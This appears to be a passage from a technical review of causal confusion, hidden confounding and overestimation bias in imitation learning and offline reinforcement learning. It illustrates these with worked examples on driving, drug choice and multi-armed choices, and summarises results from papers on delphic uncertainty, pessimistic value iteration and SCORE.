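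Both descriptions can fit the worked example. The two probabilities differ for the light alone (0.95 and 0.286), but they are equal for the light and the true hazard together, because the hazard fully determines what the expert does. A network that could see every hazard clearly would make no errors if it followed the road and about 29 per 1,000 steps if it followed the light. Plain cloning should find the better policy, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

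The example also shows how covariate shift magnifies a small training error. A hazard with the light off occurs on 1.4% of the expert's steps, because the light comes on one step later. The copying driver, which never brakes, meets this situation on 28.6% of its steps, 20 times as often. Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to estimate such ratios, then reweighting the expert's examples by them. With a weight of 20, the roughly 14 missed hazards per 1,000 expert steps count as 286 errors, the number the copying driver would make in 1,000 steps of its own. This works only if the expert sometimes visits the states that the learner reaches. If the expert never does, and the network cannot represent the expert's policy, an expert has to correct the learner as it acts.

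Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning does well on common benchmarks, using seven tasks with 25 demonstrations each. The clone scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d against 5,496. They also report that de Haan and colleagues' weak cloning results improved to a reasonable level with stronger optimisation and different networks, which suggests that some of the reported failures came from poor training. But cloning could still fail in tasks where the learner cannot see everything, and Spencer and colleagues say that an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with infinite data.

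*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses that situation. In one example, an expert who knows which of five levers is best repeatedly chooses one to pull, picking the best with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The imitator sees only the pulls and payouts, and has to work out which lever is best as it goes along.

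The expert's pull of lever 3 is good evidence that lever 3 is best, because the expert is six times as likely to pull it if it is. The imitator's own pull is no evidence, but a model that only predicts the next action from the record so far treats both pulls alike. When the imitator pulls lever 3 and it fails to pay out, the model multiplies the odds of lever 3 against any other lever by six for the pull and divides them by only three for the failure. The failed pull therefore doubles the odds the model gives lever 3.

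Ortega and colleagues propose treating the imitator's past actions as interventions, so that only the payouts count as evidence. They show three simulated runs of 20 pulls for each approach. The imitator that also treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two runs, while the one that used only the payouts was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation holds regardless of how many demonstrations the model has seen.

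The three accounts lead to different expectations about what would help.

| Account | More demonstrations | Expert correction as the learner acts | Removing past actions from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causes (de Haan and colleagues) | Do not reliably reveal which inputs are causes | Helps, most efficiently where candidate policies disagree | Helps if the past action is only a nuisance feature |
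| Feedback and covariate shift (Spencer and colleagues) | Enough if the network can represent the expert's policy | Helps, but a simulator may be enough if the expert visits all the relevant states | Weakens the loop, but may remove information the policy needs |
| Hidden variables (Ortega and colleagues) | Leave the bias in place | Needed, from an expert who knows the hidden variable | Does not reveal the hidden variable |

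DAgger's success is consistent with all three accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the others. The worked example shows why correction works. Suppose the copying driver drives for as long as the expert did, with the light off throughout, and the expert labels every step. Braking is then the right action on 17.5% of the light-off steps in the combined data, up from 2%. With this data, a driver that reads the road correctly 90% of the time learns to brake when it sees a hazard. It still cannot release the brake, because all its examples with the light on come from the expert's own driving. A second round, in which it drives with the light stuck on, corrects that.

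The effect of more data is a better test. Codevilla and colleagues' result is evidence against simply collecting more of the same demonstrations, but it does not refute Spencer and colleagues, who promise success only when the network can represent the expert's policy. A policy that sees a single image may be unable to represent it, because one image does not show how fast other cars are moving. The worked example suggests that whether more data helps depends on how well the learner can see the hazard. More data will eventually correct the policy if the learner sees every hazard clearly, but if its reading is right only 90% of the time, copying the brake light remains the best policy in training however much data there is.

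### Confusion without feedback

Robots can also learn nuisance features unrelated to their own past actions. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may infer the cup's position from the bowl's. If the two positions always differ by the same amount, the data cannot determine how much weight the policy should give each object. A policy that weights them equally would miss the cup by 5 cm if someone moved the bowl by 10 cm. The weights are undetermined only if one input is an exact linear function of the others, although *CIVIL* says that any correlation between the inputs is enough. If the correlation is strong but not exact, the data do determine the weights, but only a few examples distinguish the inputs, as with the 29 steps in 1,000 where the brake light is wrong.

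In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested such a cue on a real robot arm. In their "Bookshelf" task, the arm had to pull a target book out horizontally, or vertically if another book was stacked on top of it. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each movement occurred more often with a particular background colour. In the tests the background was always white, the colour associated with the horizontal pull. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, causing that book to fall.

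To correct this, they recorded which of 25 trial runs succeeded and estimated how the policy's expected success would change if each demonstration had slightly more weight in training. They used these estimates to choose which demonstrations to keep. The method mainly removed horizontal pulls against a white background, which made the dataset more balanced. A policy trained on the new dataset succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), compared with 11 before. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports the same experiment and success rates, so it is not independent confirmation.

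The robot's movements had no effect on the background, so this failure involved no feedback loop. The correlation was in the demonstrations, and the researchers broke it by choosing test conditions where it did not hold. The stacked book was also visible, so the policy had the information it needed.

Agia and colleagues also tried a method that looks for differences between successful and failed runs. It seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background. The background was white in every test, so it could not distinguish failures from successes.

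## What goes wrong when logged data leave out the reason for an action?

Offline reinforcement learning has to estimate what each action leads to, whereas behavioral cloning only has to reproduce the logged actions. These estimates can be wrong if whoever chose the actions knew something that the log omits. For example, a doctor may choose a drug based on how ill the patient looks but record only the drug and the outcome, which makes severity a hidden confounder.

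As *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains, selecting the logged cases with a particular action also changes the mix of hidden circumstances among them. Let x be the recorded state, a the action, r the reward and u the unrecorded variable. The log gives the first of these quantities, while a policy needs the second:

P(r | x, a) = Σ_u P(r | x, a, u) P(u | x, a)

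P(r | x, do(a)) = Σ_u P(r | x, a, u) P(u | x)

They differ only in the last factor, and this does not matter if u has no effect on the reward.

### A log that ranks two drugs the wrong way round

In the earlier example, the expensive and cheap treatments appeared to differ in the log when they did not. A log can also make a real difference appear reversed, as in this example with invented numbers.

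| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% |
| Recover on drug A | 50% | 90% |
| Recover on drug B | 30% | 80% |
| Doctors prescribe drug A to | 80% | 20% |

Drug A is better for both groups. But 80% of the patients who receive it are severe cases, compared with 20% of those who receive B, so the log shows these recovery rates:

Drug A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

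Drug B: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%

If the log includes severity, the backdoor adjustment corrects the comparison:

do(A): 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

do(B): 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

Drug B therefore looks 12 percentage points better when it is really 15 points worse. If the log omits severity, the analyst cannot make the adjustment, which requires each drug's recovery rate within each severity group.

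A learner that takes the logged recovery rates at face value will give everyone drug B and predict that 70% of them will recover, but only 55% will. Under the doctors, 64% recovered. A clone of the doctors' policy that cannot see severity would give each drug to half the patients at random, and 62.5% would recover, so in this example copying the doctors works better than trying to improve on them.

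### Why more data do not help

If the log covers 200 patients, half on each drug, the 95% confidence interval for drug B's apparent lead is about 12 ± 13 points, so an analyst might still doubt that B is better. With 20,000 patients, the interval shrinks to about 12 ± 1.3 points and the analyst would no longer have that doubt, even though B is still the worse drug.

In a hypothetical second hospital, all patients are equally ill and doctors choose between the drugs by tossing a coin. Drug A cures 58% of them and drug B cures 70%. This hospital produces exactly the same log as the first one, but here B really is the better drug. Nobody can tell from the log which hospital produced it, however many patients it covers. In causal inference, an effect that cannot be determined from the data is called nonidentifiable.

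### Delphic uncertainty

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, turn this ambiguity into a measure. They define a compatible world as a complete model of the hidden variable, the behaviour policy, the rewards and the transitions that reproduces the distribution of the logged data. The two hospitals are two such worlds. The delphic uncertainty of an action is the variance of its expected value across compatible worlds. If w is a world and θ the parameters of the value model within it, the total variance of the value Q splits into three parts:

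Var(Q) = E_w[ E_θ[Var(Q | θ, w)] ] + E_w[ Var_θ(E[Q | θ, w]) ] + Var_w( E_θ[E[Q | θ, w]] )

- The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment.
- The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the parameters.
- The third is delphic uncertainty. It can remain even with infinite data in an environment without chance.

Depending on the hospital, drug A cures either 58% or 70% of patients, and drug B cures either 70% or 55%. If the two hospitals are equally plausible, the standard deviation of the cure rate across the two is 6 percentage points for A and 7.5 for B.

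Pace and colleagues measure the strength of confounding by Γ, the largest factor by which the probability of an action in a given state differs between two values of the hidden variable. In the drug example, Γ = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A value of 1 means that the hidden variable has no influence on the action. Γ does not measure how much the hidden variable affects the outcome, so a high value does not necessarily mean a large bias.

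One method trains a set of models that all fit the log but make different assumptions about the hidden variable. It then subtracts a multiple λ of the variance between the models' predictions from the learner's target value. This makes the learner avoid actions whose value depends heavily on what the log leaves out.

The method was tested on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The learner had access to four measurements, including heart rate and blood pressure, and could give any combination of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It received a reward of +1 if the patient became well enough to leave and −1 if the patient died. One patient in five had diabetes. The behaviour policy used this information to choose treatments, but the dataset did not record it.

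The three measures mostly tracked what they were meant to track. Epistemic uncertainty fell most as the dataset grew, and aleatoric uncertainty rose most as the researchers added noise to the reward. Delphic uncertainty rose most with Γ, and more data did not reduce it. It was also highest for vasopressors, the only treatment that diabetes confounded in this simulator.

The table shows average returns at Γ = 46, on a scale from 0 to 100.

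| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Learning by interaction with the simulator | 67.8 |
| Conservative Q-learning with the delphic penalty | 54.9 |
| Behavioural cloning | 38.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 31.1 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 18.5 |

The last two are standard offline methods that guard against estimation error from small samples, which did not protect them from confounding. Both did worse than cloning, as in the drug example. The form of the penalty also mattered. The learner scored only 24.6 when it instead had to exclude every action above a threshold of delphic uncertainty.

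The penalty can lower the value of an action that looks too good, but it cannot raise the value of one that looks too bad. In the drug example, drug A's logged recovery rate is 12 points below its true rate, and the penalty lowers it further. The learner switches to A only if the penalty on B exceeds the penalty on A by more than 12 points. The measure also depends on which models the researchers train. They used ten for sepsis, although the number of compatible worlds is unlimited, and they leave open how best to choose among them.

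### What the log can still establish

Even without any assumption about severity, the log puts bounds on each drug's recovery rate. Half the patients took drug A and 58% of them recovered, which is 29% of all patients. The other half took B, and anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered on A. If everyone took A, between 29% and 79% would therefore recover. The same calculation for B gives 35% to 85%. The true rates, 70% for A and 55% for B, fall within these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to show which drug is better. A cautious learner that chose the drug with the better worst case would choose B, even though A is better.

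These bounds assume only that the outcome has known limits. An analyst can narrow them by also assuming a maximum for Γ, but Pace and colleagues point out that this maximum must come from knowledge of the field and that the resulting bounds are often still wide.

An instrument, which is a recorded variable that shifts the action, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through the action, allows a more precise answer. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly.

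These three conditions are not quite enough, because the standard method also assumes that the hidden variable adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the action. Suppose that on random days a large delivery of drug A leads the doctors to give it to 90% of severe and 60% of mild cases. The share of patients on A rises from 50% to 75%, and overall recovery rises from 64% to 67%. Dividing the 3-point gain by the 25-point increase gives an estimated benefit of 12 points for A. The ranking is now right, but the true average benefit is 15 points. A helps severe cases by 20 points and mild ones by only 10, which violates the assumption. The estimate is too low because the deliveries mostly changed the treatment of mild cases, which benefit less.

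A proxy is a recorded indicator of the hidden variable. Suppose the log contains a severity flag that is right for 90% of patients in each group, and the doctors' choices depend only on true severity. Adjusting for the flag gives 64.4% for drug A and 62.0% for B, which ranks the drugs correctly but misses most of A's advantage. If the flag is right for only 80% of patients in each group, the adjusted figures are 61.2% and 66.0%, and B looks better again. In the experiment with logged data in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, adjusting for a noisy indicator helped more as confounding became stronger. But the noise there was small, and a poor indicator can leave the ranking wrong, as in the drug example.

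Proximal causal learning can remove the remaining bias by using two proxies:

- The first is related to the action but has no further connection with the outcome once the action and the hidden variable are known. An urgency code from the ambulance crew might qualify.
- The second is related to the outcome but has no further connection with the action or the first proxy once the hidden variable is known. This might be the result of an earlier blood test that arrives after the doctor has chosen the drug.

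The method also needs a completeness condition, which roughly means that any variation in the hidden variable must show up in the proxies. An analyst can check from the log that an instrument shifts the action, but most of the other conditions involve the hidden variable, so the analyst has to justify them with outside knowledge.

### Learning from a demonstrator with better sensors

A robot or game-playing agent faces the same problem if it learns from a demonstrator that could see more than it can. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the video game Pong. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot reach it. If the learner cannot see the opponent, shots to the centre look more effective than they are.

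Their method extends the worst-case bound from the drug example to a sequence of actions. For the action the demonstrator took, it uses the observed reward and next state. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. On twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden, the method averaged 1.04, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. A standard deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate action values, scored 0.10 with the same demonstrations.

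Confounding may not explain all of this gap. A DQN that played the masked games itself, and so had no confounded data, scored only 0.13 after the same million steps and usually did not begin to improve until after three million. The new method also lowers the value of actions the demonstrator did not take, which could reduce ordinary estimation errors as well as confounding bias.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, apply a related idea to simulated robots whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at a joint. The logs come from agents with all their sensors, while the learner lacks one or more of them. From the logs they estimate an upper bound V on the value of each state:

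V(s) = max_a [ P(a | s) (R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]) + P(not a | s) (b + γ max V) ]

R(s, a) is the average logged reward, s′ is the next state, and b is a known upper limit on the reward. The second part assumes the best possible result whenever the demonstrator did something else. The proof that repeated updates converge to a valid bound also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in every state. With continuous actions, any exact action has probability zero, so the practical version replaces the probabilities with estimated densities and searches only nearby states. The proof does not cover these approximations.

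The learner then trains in the simulator with γV(s′) − V(s), scaled by a constant, added to each reward. This technique, called potential-based reward shaping, encourages the learner to move towards promising states. An inaccurate bound may slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best.

Juliani and colleagues tested 18 combinations of robot and missing sensors. They compared their method with an unshaped agent, an agent shaped by values from conservative Q-learning on the same logs, and an agent with a memory of past observations. The table gives the best average return in five of these cases, and the averages over all 18 relative to the unshaped agent.

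| Missing information | Unshaped | Conservative Q-learning | Causal bound | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper: torso and all joint angles | 304 | 557 | 305 | 460 |
| HalfCheetah: angle of the front tip | 2,013 | 2,039 | 2,055 | 7,957 |
| Ant: forward speed of the torso | 3,084 | 2,792 | 3,389 | 994 |
| Ant: one rotation speed of the torso | 3,750 | 3,190 | 2,963 | 1,225 |
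| Mean over 18 cases | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.93 |
| Median over 18 cases | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

Of the two shaped agents that used the same logs, the one shaped with values from conservative Q-learning did worse on average than an agent with no logs, while the one shaped with the causal bound usually did better. One would expect this if confounding had distorted the Q-learning values. But the results varied widely between runs. In the first Hopper case, the standard deviations were 836 for the causal bound and 1,123 for the unshaped agent. In Hopper, the causal bound's benefit tended to be larger when the missing measurement was more strongly related to later rewards, but it shrank again when the robot had lost information essential to the task.

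The agent with memory had the highest mean because it did extremely well in a few cases, but its median was below that of the unshaped agent. It learned from its own actions, not from logs, so confounding in logged data could not mislead it. Its success suggests that the main difficulty in those cases was partial observation, since an agent can often work out a missing speed or angle from earlier observations. Memory protects a policy less when the policy learns from logs. Pace and colleagues note that a longer history can reveal the hidden variable but also widens the mismatch between the logged behaviour and the learned policy, as in the lever example of Ortega and colleagues.

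### Evidence from real records

With real medical records, researchers usually don't know the hidden variable and can't run the learned policy to see how well it does, as they can in a simulator. Pace and colleagues therefore took records from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Bern and hid up to 14 recorded variables, such as age, weight and diagnosis. They trained policies for giving fluids and vasopressors without these variables, then used the hidden variables to estimate how well each policy would have done.

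Conservative Q-learning scored 68.2 and the delphic method 67.6 when no variables were hidden. When all 14 variables were hidden (Γ ≈ 200), they scored 59.3 and 62.2, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1. The delphic method's advantage is much smaller than in the sepsis simulator. Part of the fall in both scores would occur without bias, because even an unbiased policy would do worse if it did not know a patient's age.

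Six clinicians also compared treatments for 45 artificial patient histories, without knowing which method had proposed them. They generally preferred the delphic policy to cloning when confounding was strong, and cloning when it was weak. Their rankings reflect the outcomes they expected, since nobody treated a patient with either policy. Hiding known variables also can test only confounders that the hospital recorded. The records probably omit other reasons for the doctors' decisions, and Pace and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate how those reasons affected the results.

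A randomised trial provides a better check, because chance decides who receives the treatment. The Women's Health Initiative ran a trial of hormone replacement therapy alongside an observational study. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) describes the therapy as a clear case in which confounding made a policy based on observational data harmful. It uses data from both studies to compare ordinary policy learning with a method that allows for hidden confounders. The ordinary policies did harm across a range of assumed benefits from the therapy, while the robust ones improved on a known baseline. The patients and their clinical outcomes were real, but the researchers combined the outcomes into a single score and added the assumed benefit. The therapy's history is therefore evidence that hidden confounding can harm patients, but the comparison is weaker evidence that the robust method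 would have prevented that harm.

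## How does epistemic uncertainty make a poor action look good?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data and is not a feature the agent sees. An offline learner estimates each action's value from its dataset and picks the action with the highest estimate, so its policy and the errors in its estimates depend on the same data. If a rarely tried action happened to turn out well in the dataset, its estimate is too high, and the learner is more likely to choose it. This can happen even if the dataset records every reason for every action.

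### Three parts of the loss

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyse how much return a learned policy π̂ loses compared with the best policy π*. They define an error ι(s, a) for every state and action. It equals the true expected reward, plus the learner's own estimate of what follows, minus the learner's estimate Q̂(s, a). The error is negative where the learner overestimates. Over a task of H steps, the loss is exactly

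V*(s) − V^π̂(s) = −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(s_h, π*) − Q̂_h(s_h, π̂)]

Here E_π̂ averages over the states and actions that the learned policy would meet, and E_π* over those that the best policy would meet.

- The first sum is the **spurious correlation**. It measures how much the learner overestimates the actions it will take.
- The second is the **intrinsic uncertainty**, or how much the learner underestimates the actions of the best policy. The best policy depends only on the environment, so luck in the data cannot steer it towards actions with large errors.
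- The third is the **optimisation error**. It compares the learner's estimates for the best policy's actions with those for its own. It cannot be positive if the learner always picks the highest estimate.

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many possible datasets. This holds for an action that someone picks before seeing the data, but not for the action with the highest estimate, because overestimating an action's value makes it more likely to rank highest. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and the learner has one sample of each, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Each action's estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54.

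### A choice between ten actions

That error doesn't reduce the expected reward, because all the actions are equally good. Now suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.5 and appears 100 times in the log, while the other nine have a mean of 0 and appear once each. The noise still has variance 1, so the average of N samples has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 0.1 for the good action and 1 for each poor one.

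Each poor action has a 69% chance of an estimate below 0.5, so all nine fall below it only about 4% of the time (0.69⁹). A learner that takes the highest estimate therefore picks a poor action about 96% of the time, compared with 90% for a random choice. The estimated reward of the chosen action averages about 1.49, but the actual reward averages about 0.02.

More samples of the good action would not help, because even with that action's exact mean, the learner would still choose wrongly 96% of the time. With 100 samples of every action, it would choose wrongly only about 0.2% of the time.

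The learner can also improve its choice by subtracting 2/√N from each estimate before comparing them. This lowers the good action's estimate by 0.2 and each poor action's estimate by 2. A poor action is now chosen only if its sample is above about 2.3. Each has about a 1% chance of that, so the learner picks one of the nine poor actions about 9% of the time. The table splits the average loss under both rules into the three parts.

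| | Highest estimate | Highest estimate after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 1.47 | −0.12 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Optimisation error | −0.99 | −0.03 |
| Total loss | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The penalty makes the learner underestimate the good action's value by 0.2, which appears as intrinsic uncertainty, but it also stops the learner from overestimating the actions it picks.

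### How the error spreads over several steps

The rewards are noisy in this example, but randomness in which state follows an action can have the same effect. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a society in which people are born into a good or a bad state with equal probability. Good deeds make a good state more likely later on, and people receive a high return only if they end in a good state. Most people behave well, so the records contain few people who behaved badly, and some of those ended in a good state by luck. A robot that learns from the records without considering uncertainty may conclude that bad behaviour leads to a high return.

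For example, suppose that 60% of people who behave well end in a good state, compared with 40% of those with any given vice. The records cover thousands of well-behaved people but only four people with each vice. A vice looks better than good behaviour if at least three of its four people ended well, and the probability of that is 18%. With ten different vices, the chance that at least one looks better is 86%.

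The error can also spread to actions that the learner has tried many times, because its estimate for an action includes its estimate of the state that follows. Suppose one door always leads to the ten-action choice above, another always gives a reward of 0.8, and the log contains thousands of examples of each. A learner that takes the highest estimate and ignores discounting would value the first door above 0.8 in about 88% of datasets. It would then go through that door and usually pick an action worth 0.

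The learner can't detect this from how often the log shows someone using the first door, because the uncertainty is about what comes after that door. If the learner applies the penalty to the ten later actions and carries the result back, it prefers the first door in only about 2% of datasets. Jin and colleagues note that the problem gets worse in longer tasks, because it is harder for a dataset to cover every state and action well.

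### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues turn the penalty into a general method, pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards through the task:

1. It starts at the last step, after which there are no more rewards.
2. For each state and action, it uses the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value it has already computed for the next state.
3. It subtracts a margin Γ(s, a), which is larger where there are fewer data, and limits the result to the range of possible returns.
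4. It picks the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value when it moves to the step before.

Online methods often add a similar margin to encourage exploration. Here the learner subtracts the margin instead, because it cannot collect more data to check a promising guess.

The guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, no estimate from step 2 misses its target by more than Γ at any state, action or step. The penalised estimates are then never too high, and they are too low by at most 2Γ. The spurious correlation therefore cannot add to the loss. Nor can the optimisation error, because the learner always picks the highest value. This leaves only the intrinsic uncertainty:

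V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

The average on the right is over the best policy's path, so it doesn't matter how well the data cover other paths. When states and actions are few enough to count, Γ for a given action in a given state shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state. The learner does not need to know in advance which path is best. Jin and colleagues call this the oracle property.

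This lets the learner do better than the policy that produced the log. In the ten-action example, a clone of the log would take the good action 100 times out of 109 and earn about 0.46, slightly more than the penalised rule's 0.45. But if the log also held 1,000 samples of an eleventh action worth 0, the clone's average reward would fall to about 0.05, while the penalised rule would still earn about 0.45.

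In the ten-action example, the guarantee requires all ten estimates to be within their margins at once. With a margin of 2/√N, each estimate is within its margin about 95% of the time, but all ten are only 63% of the time. A margin of 2.8/√N raises this to about 95% and reduces the chance of a poor choice to about 1%. The bound on the loss is then 2 × 0.28 = 0.56, which is useless because even the worst choice loses only 0.5. With 400 samples of the good action, the bound falls to 0.28, which rules out a poor choice whenever all ten estimates are within their margins, even if each poor action still has only one sample.

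Jin and colleagues prove that when the rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, no method can improve on this bound in the worst case by more than factors that grow with the number of features and steps. The proof also assumes that the logged reward and next state depend only on the recorded state and action, so it does not cover hidden confounding, which pessimism about sample size does not remove.

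### Is pessimism really the best rule?

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) challenges the idea that pessimism is generally the best choice. It studies rules that add α/√N to each action's estimated reward, where N is the number of times the action was sampled, and then choose the action with the highest result. A negative α is pessimistic, a positive α is optimistic, and α = 0 leaves the estimates unchanged. The paper proves that, for a given set of sample counts, all three kinds of rule have nearly the same worst-case loss as long as α is not too large in either direction.

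This is consistent with the earlier bound because the two results use different standards. The plain worst case includes problems where the best action has only one sample, and no rule can do well on those. Jin and colleagues instead compare the loss with how well the data cover the best policy. Xiao and colleagues propose a similar standard, which allows more loss when the value of the best action is harder to estimate, and find that it does favour pessimism.

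Pessimism can do harm if the means in the ten-action example are reversed. Suppose the action with 100 samples is worth 0 and the nine with one sample each are worth 0.5. A learner that takes the highest estimate almost always picks one of the better actions. With the penalty of 2/√N, it picks the worse action about 40% of the time.

Pessimism works well when the log contains many samples of at least one good action. Optimism needs many samples of every action worse than some good one, which is a stricter condition. Xiao and colleagues therefore expect pessimism to do better more often. If there are ten actions and a random one of them has many samples, the bound on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least 90%. With only two actions, the figure is 50%. These results compare bounds on the loss, but their simulations also included cases that favoured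 each rule. The case for pessimism therefore depends partly on how logs are collected, since people rarely collect data from a policy that avoids every good action.

### From sample counts to neural networks

A robot may never be in exactly the same state twice, so a learner can't measure its uncertainty by counting how often it has tried an action in that state. Deng, Fu and colleagues propose SCORE, which instead estimates the uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks. Their paper on this method has appeared under two titles, which begin with "Spurious Correlation Reduction" and "False Correlation Reduction".

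SCORE trains five networks, called critics, to estimate Q. The standard deviation of their answers, u(s, a), serves as the measure of uncertainty, on the assumption that the critics agree where there are plenty of data and differ where there are few. Critic i learns to predict the target

r + γ Q_i(s′, a′) − β u(s, a)

where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since the critics learn from penalised targets, the penalty also carries back to earlier actions.

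The policy then learns to choose actions for which the lowest of the five critics' estimates is high. A second term penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. This imitation term keeps the policy close to the data early in training, when disagreement between the barely trained critics is a poor measure of uncertainty. Its weight can then be reduced to let the policy move away from the logged behaviour. In the fastest of three settings, the weight falls by 4% every 10,000 training steps, which leaves about 1.7% of it after a million steps. In the slowest, it stays constant.

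Deng, Fu and colleagues tested SCORE on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of logged data that includes data from simulated robots. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, SCORE averaged 77.0. Pessimistic bootstrapping, which also penalises disagreement among critics, averaged 76.6, and conservative Q-learning averaged 70.5. SCORE's lead over pessimistic bootstrapping was much smaller than the reported spread of about 2 points, but SCORE trained about three times as fast. More than four-fifths of its lead over conservative Q-learning came from three datasets. Papers on later methods report higher scores on similar data.

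The experiments that removed or changed one part of SCORE say more about the cause of the failures:

- Without the uncertainty penalty, the estimated values rose and performance fell. On one dataset from the two-legged robot Walker2d, the fall was severe.
- With β = 2, the estimates quickly became extremely negative and the policy learned little. Values of β from 0.1 to 0.5 all worked about equally well.
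- With three critics instead of five, the uncertainty estimates were unreliable and performance was unstable.
- Without the imitation term, the estimated uncertainty on a dataset from a single Hopper policy rose rapidly and then swung between enormous values.
- On data from a single policy, the fastest fading of the imitation term led to good results at first but a collapse later in training.

The last two results suggest that disagreement among critics was not enough to keep the policy safe when the data covered only a narrow range of behaviour.

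These experiments support the view that overestimated values mislead the policy, but they do not test the kind of luck in the ten-action example. Deng, Fu and colleagues point out that the simulated robots are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same reward and next state. The errors must therefore have another source, such as the networks' estimates for actions and states missing from the data. A network can overestimate an action that never appears in the log, whereas every action in the ten-action example had at least one sample.

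### Is this a spurious correlation?

The effect also has older names. Economists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. In reinforcement learning it is called maximisation bias, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

These names describe an overestimate, which does not always lead to a bad choice. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the log has 100 samples of each, the highest estimate still averages 0.15, but choosing that action loses no reward. In the earlier ten-action example, the learner loses reward because the poor actions have far fewer samples than the good one. The decomposition by Jin and colleagues makes this clearer by separating errors on the learned policy's path from errors on the best policy's path. The guarantee for pessimism relies on that distinction.

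However, "spurious correlation" does not fit the effect very well. The term usually means that neither of two quantities causes the other. Here, the error in an action's estimate helps cause the learner's choice. Raising a poor action's estimate by 1, with everything else unchanged, would make the learner more likely to pick it. The learner's mistake is to treat a high estimate as good evidence of a high value, no matter how few samples it rests on.

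Removing the spurious correlation does not necessarily remove the loss. Suppose the learner picks an action using one dataset, then re-estimates all the values from a fresh dataset of the same size. The new errors are independent of its choice, so the spurious-correlation term is zero on average. But the action is the same, so the average loss is still 0.48. All of that loss now counts as optimisation error, because the chosen action no longer has the highest estimate. The spurious-correlation term therefore measures how far the learner overestimates its own policy, not how much reward removing the correlation would recover.

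The label can also mislead an engineer about what to look for, because there is no misleading input to remove.

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) explains that a policy may look better merely because its value estimate has a larger variance, and lists this problem separately from selection bias. In their survey, Deng and colleagues classify it as selection bias and suggest that an agent might mistakenly assume that uncertainty causes high returns. A simple learner need not assume anything about uncertainty, since it only compares estimates.

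### What if the uncertainty estimate is wrong?

A penalty works only if it is roughly the right size. In the original ten-action example, if the learner estimates the uncertainty of the nine poor actions at half its true value, it subtracts 1 from each instead of 2 and picks a poor action about 60% of the time, up from 9%. Too large a penalty is harmful in the reversed example, where the rarely tried actions are the better ones. Doubling every penalty there raises the chance of staying with the worse action from 40% to about 99%.

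Recent papers differ on how far to trust the disagreement among networks. *UNIQ* (2026) calls it a reliable indicator of uncertainty in regions missing from the training data, but says its scale depends on the task, so the same penalty can be mild in one task and severe in another. *UNIQ* therefore rescales the disagreement by conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out data to set the size of an error margin.

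But changing the scale does not help if the critic networks agree on a wrong value. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the critics became overconfident on two narrow Hopper datasets, one from an expert and one that mixed data from an expert and a partly trained policy. This made their disagreement a less useful measure of uncertainty outside the data, where the penalty matters most. Training the critics to differ can reduce this problem, but it requires more computation and gives worse results on other datasets.

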